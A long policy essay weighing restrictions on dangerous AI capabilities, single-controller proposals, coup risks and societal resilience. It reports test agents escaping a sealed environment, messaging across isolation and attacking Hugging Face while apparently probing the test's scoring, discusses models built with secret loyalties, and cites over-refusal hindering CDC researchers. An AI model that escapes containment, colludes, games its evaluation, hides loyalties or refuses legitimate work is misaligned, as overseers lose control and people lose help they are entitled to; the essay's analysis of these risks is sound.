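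Anderljung and Hazell apply their reasoning to a 2021 experiment in which two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules, and used it to find them instead. Within hours it had listed more than 40,000, including some that it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Once somebody releases such a chemical, the damage is hard to limit, and punishment comes too late. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour keeping models of this kind on the developer's computers, blocking the most toxic results, recording who asked for what, and approving access for researchers who work on antidotes.

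The two researchers who built MegaSyn concede that restricting the AI would not stop everyone. They built it from public data and software, so a capable person could build something similar. They also think that controls on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more than controls on the AI. They would still restrict the AI because fewer people could then cause harm.

The case for restricting access is much weaker for fraudulent emails written to deceive a particular person. They look like ordinary marketing, so a model that refused to write them would also refuse a lot of honest work, and the recipient's mail provider can catch many of them. A developer that restricted every misuse as tightly as help with making nerve agents would make its model far less useful and prevent little additional serious harm.

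#### The cost to honest researchers

An obvious objection to restricting access is that the people who most need advanced biology are often the ones protecting everyone else. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. The investigation also found that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because drug developers and public-health workers depend on the answers. A filter that slows the response to an outbreak could itself lead to deaths. Anderljung and Hazell mention another drawback, that academics who can't use the best models can't examine them for faults.

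Supporters of restriction can answer that the CDC is about the easiest institution in the world to verify, so the problem was that nobody had arranged its access beforehand. That answer is good for the CDC but weaker for a small laboratory in a poor country, which may have just as good a reason to ask but be unknown to anyone at an AI company.

Anderljung and Hazell nonetheless expect restrictions to become more necessary. More capable models can do more damage when people misuse them, and some of that damage will be hard to limit afterwards. They also expect restrictions to hinder honest users less as developers get better at telling them apart from dangerous ones.

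### Keeping capabilities from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same idea to whole countries. Governments can deter each other because each has something to lose. Terrorists are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to limit what terrorists can do. The plan has three parts because a terrorist could build a dangerous AI, steal one or use somebody else's.

*Compute security* is meant to prevent the first. Anyone selling high-end AI chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and would have to report resales. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Software in the chips could also disable them if somebody moved them to an unauthorised place. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling without ending it.

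*Information security* is meant to prevent theft and leaks of model weights and research. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop well-funded terrorist groups and employees who might publish weights on principle, but not the intelligence service of a rival superpower. They argue that stopping a superpower could take years and would drive away foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also think that publishing the weights of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival state, because a terrorist group is much more likely than a government to make a biological weapon.

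The third part, *AI security*, covers models that companies offer to the public, since a terrorist could use one without stealing it. It includes safeguards and know-your-customer checks, which banks already use to verify identity. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test the safeguards, partly because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. But they prefer legal liability to a licensing system. If a company were presumed partly responsible when somebody used its model to build a weapon, it would have a reason to keep improving its safeguards, whereas a regulator might not know which methods were currently best.

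All three parts can fail, so Hendrycks and colleagues combine them. They say nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, and that its main benefit is time to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen critical infrastructure. The policy researcher Helen Toner doubts that nonproliferation is the right goal, but she would agree that the extra time is valuable.

#### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international "red line" against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. One objection is that any such line is arbitrary, because virologists differ in what they know, a model may be expert at one task and poor at another, and no sharp boundary separates the relevant knowledge from ordinary biology.

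Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers proposed in *Science* to limit access to a narrow band of new, sensitive pathogen data while leaving most biological data open. They compare this to the rules for medical records, which protect patients and still allow research. Yet Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers, says that no framework with expert backing identifies which data are dangerous. Some developers have had to decide for themselves which viruses to leave out of training.

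Arbitrary lines are common in law and often useful. A government has to control some chemicals and not others, even when some of those it leaves off the list are almost as dangerous as some of those on it. A line can be worth having if it prevents enough harm to justify the burdens it imposes, and regulators can move it as they learn more. Drawing lines is harder for AI because a very capable model might help design a new pathogen, which a list of known pathogens would not cover.

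People also disagree about whether to publish the rules. Anderljung and Hazell point out that people can use exact rules to work out how to stay just inside them, which is why tax authorities don't explain how they detect fraud. But a scientist who breaks a secret rule can't know what to change, and can't show that the company made a mistake. Publishing the rules is fairer to honest users but makes the rules less effective against dishonest ones, and I know of no proposal that fully resolves this conflict.

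### When ability and motive come apart

Mass murder has been rare partly because the people who want to commit it usually can't. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says he thinks AI could change this. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, but the warning about misuse contains an argument that the other proposals lack.

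Large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive, and Amodei suspects that people with one tend to lack the other. Somebody who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but doesn't have the skill or patience. Exceptions are rare, but they include Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks.

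An AI that could guide an average person through weeks or months of difficult work, correcting mistakes, would give the loner an expert's ability without the expert's reasons for restraint. The number of capable people, *N*, and the chance that each attacks, *p*, could then both rise. If Amodei is right, the good behaviour of today's virologists is poor evidence of how people would behave if everyone had those skills.

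Amodei thinks the best objection is that such people might not use the ability even if they had it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at a particular target, and might take more patience than most violent people have. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people are able to carry one out. But he considers this flimsy protection across millions of users over several years, especially since some terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, have been willing to prepare for a long time.

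#### Acting before anyone has proved harm

Amodei wrote that people had already used language models in attacks, but not in biological ones. People can fairly ask why they should accept restrictions to prevent something that has never happened. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas, but these came from a company's tests of its own products, not from real attacks.

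Amodei takes the objection seriously. He wants companies to act voluntarily first, and governments to begin by requiring them to disclose what they find. Stricter laws should wait for stronger evidence and target specific dangers, since badly designed rules can waste money and provoke a backlash. He thinks it may soon be time for a targeted law on biological weapons. One weakness of voluntary action is that competitors can save money by leaving safeguards out. The filters that block dangerous biology account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models.

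The amount of proof required before restricting access should depend on whether a mistake can be corrected. A company that runs a model as its own service has some room to wait for evidence because it can restrict access later, but published weights can't be recalled. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger when a company publishes a model's weights than when it offers the same model as a monitored service.

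### Defenders first

Withholding a capability from everyone would also withhold it from the people who defend against it. This matters most in computer security, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in software. The proposed solution is to give defenders the capability first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) distinguishes three policies for AI with advanced hacking skills: promote access to the less risky abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the riskiest to all but a select few defenders.

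Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain in *Beyond Glasswing* why it matters who gets access first. AI has become much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them. Developers have to test each fix, because a bad one can break the systems it is supposed to protect, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. If everyone got the same AI at once, attackers could start exploiting flaws while defenders were still testing their fixes.

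A head start lets defenders finish some repairs before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Toner calls the time from the first sight of such a capability until then an *adaptation buffer*. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier. If defenders had all eight months, an organisation that needs three months to repair its systems would be ready in time, but one that needs a year would not. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to use this buffer, Anthropic by giving its Mythos model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through a programme for verified defenders.

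Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that limiting access makes the public wait longer for useful models, prevents outsiders from checking what companies claim about them, and gives some organisations an advantage over others. They also warn that access alone won't protect a hospital or water company that has nobody to install the repairs. They want governments to help such organisations directly, starting with those whose failure would do the most damage.

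The argument only partly applies to biology. Vaccine developers would benefit from a head start, but a pathogen spreads by itself, while vaccines and treatments have to reach huge numbers of people. Amodei therefore expects defence to be less effective in biology than in computer security, and relies more on keeping the capability away from attackers.

### Two people ask the same question

Suppose a vaccine researcher and a man who wants to start a pandemic both ask an AI how a certain virus might change to escape existing immunity. The researcher wants to make a vaccine that will still work after the virus changes, while the man wants a virus that vaccines won't stop. Their wording and the correct answer are the same, so a filter that checks only the question can't distinguish them. The developer has to answer both, refuse both, or find out more about who is asking.

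A developer can begin by verifying users' identities. Linking each account to a real person lets the developer ban that person permanently and lets the police trace them after an attack. This will deter some people, but it doesn't reveal what a user intends, and someone planning an attack will pass if they have no criminal record.

Checking the institution is more informative. If a vaccine laboratory confirms that it employs the researcher, she probably has the training to use the answer and colleagues who would notice something strange. The man has no laboratory to vouch for him, but an honest scientist who works alone or has just founded a company has none either. Ivins, a biodefence researcher, would presumably have passed both checks.

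The developer can also ask what the applicant will use the answer for. If a safety committee has approved the project description, somebody else has examined the plan. The applicant may still not follow it, and some legitimate projects are dangerous even if everyone involved is honest.

A rough calculation shows the checks' combined effect. Suppose that 100,000 honest researchers and ten malicious people apply, and that one of the ten works in a real laboratory. Suppose also that the checks admit 95 per cent of laboratory staff and 1 per cent of outsiders. About 95,000 honest researchers get access and 5,000 don't. The expected number of malicious users falls from ten to about one, almost certainly the insider.

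This is better than it looks, because the insider already has much of the skill that the nine outsiders lack and so may gain less from the AI. But Amodei warns that AI could also help experts do more damage than they could alone. Checks on users' identities and institutions work best against disturbed loners and do little to stop an insider like Ivins.

Monitoring how people use their access can help guard against insiders. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). Such work can have a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic could not determine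 whether this project did. It closed the accounts because the researchers had combined sensitive work with efforts to hide their location and activities.

Concealment is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove a plan to hurt anyone. A scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable might hide her location just to use it. Anthropic may have stopped a weapons project, or it may have cut off researchers who broke its rules but meant no harm. Gounder points out that no law required Anthropic to act, so another company could have let them continue on the same evidence.

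## The case for a single controller, and the danger of concentrated power

When Anthropic closed the accounts of scientists whose work worried it, they could still take the same questions to another company. As long as each developer makes its own rules, a dangerous person can go to the least careful one. Some people conclude that a single controller should be in charge of the most dangerous systems. The main objection is that this controller might use the systems to gain control over everyone else.

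### Every developer is another possible leak

Suppose a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen that kills billions of people. One leak might then be enough for disaster, where a leak is any failure that puts the capability in the wrong hands. A thief might copy the weights, an employee might publish them, or a user might get past the safeguards. If each of *k* developers has a chance *q* of a leak in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is, as with attackers, 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* at 2 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the results are:

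| Independent developers (*k*) | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 5 | 10% | 64% |
| 10 | 18% | 87% |
| 20 | 33% | 98% |

Merging five developers into one would cut the yearly risk of a leak from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The merger would lower the risk even if the single project were four times as likely to leak as each of the five was.

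But even a lone developer has an 18 per cent chance of a leak within ten years, and a government can merge only the developers it has power over. If five of the world's eight developers were American, merging those five would cut the yearly risk of a leak from 15 per cent to 8. Better security could reduce the risk as much as a merger, since five developers with a 0.4 per cent chance each are together as safe as one with a 2 per cent chance. Leaks also aren't fully independent. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards may well get past another's, so extra developers add somewhat less risk than the table shows.

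In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how officials could arrive at a monopoly one question at a time. They first ask whether people could train the safeguards out of an open-weight model. People can, so officials restrict open weights. Then they ask whether rivals could copy a public model by training a cheaper one on its answers, whether some paying customer will get past the safeguards, and whether thieves could steal the weights from a company's data centre. A company can honestly reply only that these things are unlikely or would take time. Leicht calls the questions fair and expects such replies won't satisfy an intelligence official or a frightened politician. Anyone who insists on certainty will keep restricting access until only one organisation has it.

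### Who the controller might be

#### A state that watches everyone

Bostrom considers what a government could do once a cheap means of mass destruction had spread. Since it could no longer control the tool, it would have to monitor people instead. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer, send a drone or the police, or order an arrest. Bostrom estimates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person each year. He thinks it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

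A state without such a system might lock people up in advance, for example anyone it judged more than 1 per cent likely to try to destroy a city. At that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 prisoners could be innocent. Bostrom expects the public would accept this after a few cities had been destroyed.

Policing within countries would not be enough if a single release could kill billions, because one country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that refused because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. His second remedy is therefore global governance strong enough to compel every state. A world government could do this, and so could a superpower dominant enough to impose a plan on everyone else in an emergency. Bostrom doesn't claim that the benefits of either remedy outweigh its harms.

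#### One national or allied project

A less sweeping proposal is to put only the development of the most advanced AI under one organisation. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made this its top recommendation. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The commission wanted to win a race, but a single project could also help prevent misuse. It could pool the country's chips, and the government could protect it like its own secrets.

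Allies could share such a project. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a joint committee of Americans, Britons and Canadians oversaw the development of the atomic bomb.

#### An international body

The main precedent for international control is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The authority would license and inspect all other atomic work.

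The reasoning came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the US State Department had published that March. Inspectors would struggle to tell a national power programme from a weapons programme, because much of the work was the same. But if the authority alone were allowed to do the dangerous work, any country that did it would plainly be breaking the rules.

The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working and insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

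An international AI project would face the same dispute over who goes first. The leading country would not want to give up its lead before the controls worked, and its rivals would not want to accept them while it kept its lead. The international body would have to control the supply of advanced chips instead of uranium mines.

The idea still has supporters. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, weighs the arguments for a joint project and sets out a preferred design. Forethought has also discussed a model based on Intelsat, the consortium that several countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. A project of this kind would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon, which might make a coalition led by the United States acceptable to other members. Such a coalition would be easier to set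 up than Baruch's plan because it wouldn't need the consent of its main rival, but without that consent it wouldn't control the rival either.

### How a controller could keep everyone else behind

Most technologies are hard to monopolise for long. Leicht points out that owning a printing press doesn't help anyone stop others from printing. One of the few times a modern state failed to contain a powerful technology was the Crypto Wars, when the US government tried to restrict strong encryption. Encryption is only mathematics and software, which people could copy freely.

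AI differs because it depends on expensive chips in large data centres, and because the controller could use the AI itself to preserve the monopoly. Leicht describes three ways of doing so. The controller could use its best systems to watch anyone who was catching up, use them to speed up its own research and widen its lead, and monitor who makes advanced chips and what people do with them. He concludes that a lockdown of AI could be stable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, add that a leading project could buy up more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their training. (Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to deter one another from seeking such dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.)

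The weak point in Leicht's account is that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, according to Davidson and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years. To keep that ability to itself, a controller would have to police ever smaller machines, which would be closer to Bostrom's surveillance than to a register of data centres. Staying ahead at the frontier is easier, because development there is getting more expensive.

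Leicht doesn't want a lockdown, but he expects governments to attempt one whatever anyone argues, because the dangers are real and governments have always sought control of powerful weapons. He would therefore rather influence its form, by dividing the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outsiders.

### How a controller could seize power

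Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and they can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection. They consider systems better than the best human experts at things like designing weapons, hacking and political strategy, and they think an AI company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. They see three ways in which such systems would make a coup easier:

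- *Singular loyalty.* A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. He wouldn't have to replace the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and 150 soldiers were once enough to overthrow a president.
- *Secret loyalty.* The head of an AI project could order its systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on. The allegiance might show itself only after the army had bought the systems.
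- *Exclusive access.* A few people could have the use of abilities that nobody else has, and might be able to hide how good those abilities are.

Limits on access make the third danger worse, even when the developer has good reasons for them. The abilities that would help most in a coup, such as hacking and weapons research, are also the ones that are too dangerous to release. Developers already use new models internally for months before the public gets them. If AI begins to do AI research, that gap of a few months could become a very large lead. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that the first four months of fully automated research would produce as much progress as three recent years. That is one researcher's forecast, but a much smaller speed-up would still leave the public well behind.

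A single project would increase all of these dangers. When several developers have similar abilities, they can check each other's systems for hidden loyalties. An army can also buy from more than one developer and use each supplier's AI to monitor the other suppliers' systems. If there is only one project, there may be nobody outside it who understands the technology well enough to audit it. If the project audits itself, it may have to use AI systems that share the hidden loyalty.

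This threat is as speculative as that of a pathogen any beginner could make. Davidson and colleagues say it requires AI far beyond what existed in 2025, and they make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. Mature democracies rarely have coups, largely because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions, but AI systems could replace those soldiers. Splitting development among several companies would be only a partial defence. Davidson and colleagues still see a serious risk that an executive or senior official at one of the companies would abuse their position.

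The value of a monopoly also depends on the risk of a coup. In the earlier illustration, merging five developers into one removed nearly 8 percentage points of yearly leak risk. If a seizure of power would be as bad as a leak, the merger is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly risk of a seizure by less than that. If a seizure would lead to a permanent dictatorship, and that would be twice as bad as a leak, the limit is about 4 points. Nobody can estimate either risk to within a few points, so this arithmetic cannot show that a merger is worthwhile.

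#### One failure, everywhere at once

A single controller can do enormous damage even if no one plots to abuse its power. If every ministry and regiment used the same AI, they would all share any flaw in it. Bostrom makes a similar point about politics. When countries govern themselves differently, people in a badly run one can see that something else works better. A world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow the experiment that would prove the ideology wrong.

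#### Emergencies that don't end

People tend to accept surveillance and secrecy more readily if they expect them to be temporary. But if nobody ever develops an affordable protection, the world stays permanently vulnerable, and a government that took emergency powers because of that vulnerability never has a reason to give them up.

The public would also find it hard to judge whether the emergency was real. Officials facing Szilard's dilemma would have a genuine reason to keep the evidence secret, but officials who had invented the threat could give the same reason.

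Bostrom's compromise is to build the surveillance system in advance but leave it mostly unused. He admits that this could make oppression more likely. A future leader would only have to start using the system, which is much easier than persuading a free country to build one.

### How rivals would respond

If one country put advanced AI under a single controller, other countries could still develop their own. Some argue that the United States must therefore race to build superintelligence before anyone else. This argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should see racing as dangerous. A rival that expected to become defenceless might attack before the project was finished. Haste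 would also make the developers more likely to lose control of their systems. If they succeeded, the power they gained could undermine democracy at home.

A crisis might well begin over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer to hold back if it were sure the other would too, and not a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding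 back is the better choice when *p* is above one half, so inspections that made each side more confident that the other would hold back could be enough to prevent a race. But if racing alone were worth 5, racing would be the better choice however much the state trusted its rival.

Katzke and Futerman think winning alone would be worse than an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence, because the winner would still have risked war and loss of control and might lose its democracy. This argument is persuasive when applied to a country's citizens, but the country's leaders may judge differently, since a leader who expects to command the superintelligence might not mind a weaker democracy.

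*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that inspections would work, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy. This assumption was doubtful by 2026, when the most capable models were commercial products and the same data centres could train them and serve customers. Acheson and Lilienthal faced the same problem with atomic power.

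### Should there be just one Western project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these arguments as they apply to the United States and its allies. It concludes that a single project would probably be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls this a best guess and warns against confidence in either direction. Davidson and Hadshar also wrote this analysis, so it isn't independent support for their worries about coups.

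With a single AI project, Western companies would no longer rush and cut corners on safety to beat each other. Forethought thinks this gain might be modest, because regulation could also slow the companies down, and because competitors sometimes expose each other's failings or try to look more responsible.

The effect on competition with China is unclear. Pooling chips could give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan. A country that had merged its companies to win might also find it politically harder to pause.

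A single project has fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them, but it is also a more tempting target. Forethought thinks it would probably be harder to steal from. The added security might make little difference against China, which has the skill and would have even more reason to try. It would help more against weaker thieves, who matter most if the fear is that AI will make mass destruction cheap.

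Forethought decides the matter on the remaining consideration, the concentration of power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to survive, so the public gets access to them. A monopoly might promise to share its systems and submit to oversight, but a later leader could reverse these policies. Forethought had seen no plan that explained what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

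Forethought also lists ways it could be wrong. It may be possible to secure one project but not several, and the danger from spreading world-ending technologies may outweigh the danger of concentrated power. A reader who worries more about such technologies than Forethought does could accept nearly all of its analysis and still favour a single project.

Forethought's final point is that how well a project is run probably matters more than how many projects there are, and its opponents might agree. A monopoly could be better than five careless companies if it has real checks, but worse than five well-regulated companies if it answers to nobody.

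### The Hugging Face intrusion

A controller that kept a dangerous model to itself would still have to test it and would probably want to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in an environment it believed was sealed. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

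METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

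Nobody had misused the model, and OpenAI had not released it. But the intrusion matters for the question of access because keeping a model inside its developer is one of the strictest restrictions available, and it did not prevent an attack on outsiders. An employee who wanted to cause harm could have started with the same abilities. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) therefore argues that safeguards must cover risky private uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

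Government control would not necessarily have prevented it. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures within a few weeks. The AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI for danger.

Supporters of a monopoly can reply that, as with leaks, one laboratory would have fewer such accidents than four. Leicht warns against concluding that models are safer when everyone has them. Careful organisations had these accidents because only they had models capable of causing them, and he expects worse accidents when less careful people catch up.

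### Middle courses

Several proposals would restrict dangerous capabilities without giving anyone sole control of them. Each addresses some of the objections to a monopoly but not others.

| Proposal | Objection it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A few licensed developers with strict security | Exclusive access, and a single point of failure | More places that can leak |
| One project trains the models and several companies sell access | The public gets weaker AI than the controller | The project could still build in a secret loyalty |
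| Divided authority over the project | One leader can seize control | The people who share the authority may collude |
| Outside auditors | Hidden abilities, hidden loyalties and dangerous internal use | Auditors can report a danger but may be unable to stop it |
| Emergency powers that expire | Temporary measures become permanent | A frightened legislature can keep renewing them |
| A verified agreement between states | A monopoly in one country provokes a race | A state may cheat or refuse to join |

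Davidson and colleagues suggest dividing authority by having the legislature approve appointments to the top positions and requiring several people's consent for the most dangerous decisions. Contracts could give the government and the company each a veto over dangerous projects. Davidson and colleagues also want the AI to refuse to help anyone, including a leader, get around security or insert a secret loyalty, and to alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup.

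Several papers support outside audits. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, argue for independent oversight after the escapes from testing environments. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to the systems and their training, because an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show will miss a hidden loyalty.

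In June 2026, the US government caused two leading American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, making emergency powers a practical matter. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for a middle course. A law could at least specify in advance who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, and when the order expires.

A leader who is powerful enough may ignore all of these checks, a weakness that Forethought also saw in plans for a single project. Davidson and colleagues accept this but still think the checks would help. Some are beyond one person's control, such as limits that a company builds into the systems it supplies to the government. Others prevent the opportunity from arising, since some leaders would think about seizing power only if they saw an easy way to do it. The checks have to be in place before the AI is capable enough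 to help with a coup.

Licensing a few developers makes it harder for a leader to seize power, because he would have to subdue organisations with AI as good as his own. Each additional developer raises the risk of a leak, but the danger of a coup is greatest when there is only one. In the earlier illustration, a second developer adds about 2 percentage points to the yearly leak risk, and it can check the first. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise strongly against letting only one actor have a dangerous capability, even when the public shouldn't have it. The number of developers a country can safely license depends on how well it can protect each one. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the US government couldn't secure several, but says it has no special expertise on the question.

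## The case for strengthening society instead

Restricting a dangerous capability to a few licensed developers works only while nobody else can build it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, doubts that such a plan can work for more than a couple of years. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts nearly everything that supporters of restriction believe about the danger. She rejects only their conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the one way to cope with it. She thinks that if governments enforced it seriously, it would fail and would also take away a good deal of people's freedom.

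### The same ability gets cheaper every year

Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is the most advanced systems at a given time, whatever they can do. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, however cheap it becomes to reach that level.

Frontier systems cost more with each generation, so a regulator of the frontier has only a few enormous data centres to watch. But the cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and that two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. The paper also cites an estimate that 29 organisations had by then trained 56 models with more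 computing than GPT-3.

The AI capability needed for a given misuse is fixed. Someone who wants to start a pandemic needs only a model that is good enough, not the best in the world, and a model that is good enough this year will still be good enough in five years.

Toner imagines what would have happened if nuclear technology had improved in the same way, so that each year a bomb needed less uranium and less enrichment. At first, governments could have monitored large uranium stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have had to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would have become both more invasive and less effective. She says an AI task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

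Toner objects to using chip export controls against terrorists, who can wait for the price to fall, though she doesn't oppose controls in general. Export restrictions can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but they could limit who assembles the hundreds of thousands that frontier training may require.

But cheaper computing only helps an imitator who has everything else the ability requires. If an ability depends on unpublished laboratory data, the price of chips could fall a thousandfold without enabling anyone to copy it. The scientists who want to restrict a narrow band of pathogen data are relying on this, and Toner's argument doesn't show that they are wrong.

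Toner may also be a little unfair to her opponents. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, but they describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time. She says that when she presses other supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want something modest, like delaying open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. She doesn't object to that, but she thinks they should say so, because to outsiders they seem to be calling for permanent surveillance.

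### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes instead that society use the delay before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it. The adaptation buffer is the time between when it becomes clear that AI will soon be able to do something dangerous and when almost anyone can use that ability. Society is safe if it can build adequate defences within that time. There are two ways to lengthen the buffer.

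The first is to push *W* back with short delays. Companies already do this to some extent by keeping their newest models private, with openly available equivalents following months or years later. Toner supports this kind of delay even if people call it nonproliferation. Project Glasswing is an example. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* reports that when Anthropic described its Mythos model in April 2026, it did not intend to release the model to the public.

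The second way is to bring *F* forward with better forecasts. AI companies have started trials to measure how much their models would help somebody make a biological weapon. When OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun and that work on defences should start.

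A warning that comes six months earlier gives society as much extra time to prepare as delaying access to a model by six months, and nobody loses the use of the model. But a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, whereas a delay also postpones the attacks.

Toner suggests using the time, for example, to help the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure rework their security, and to build the best AI into defensive software before attackers can use it. To guard against pandemics, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses. She says that she isn't an expert in either field and that these are only sketches.

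Some supporters of resilience put less trust in forecasts. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who publish under the name AI as Normal Technology, warn against the "false comfort of prediction" and want institutions that can react quickly to effects nobody foresaw. In practice a country needs some preparations that rely on forecasts and some that don't. A government can buy masks and backup generators without knowing which emergency is coming, because they are useful in many. But repairing a particular kind of software before attackers learn to break it requires knowing what they will soon be able to do.

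### Where society can intervene

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to its harm into five stages. Developers build the capability, it reaches users, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can intervene before each stage. The table applies their scheme to a terrorist attack on a power grid.

| Next stage | Type of measure | Example |
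|---|---|---|
| Development | Change what the model can do | Train it to refuse dangerous requests |
| Diffusion | Change who can use it | Release it gradually |
| Use | Avoidance | Detect intruders early; agree with other countries to prosecute them |
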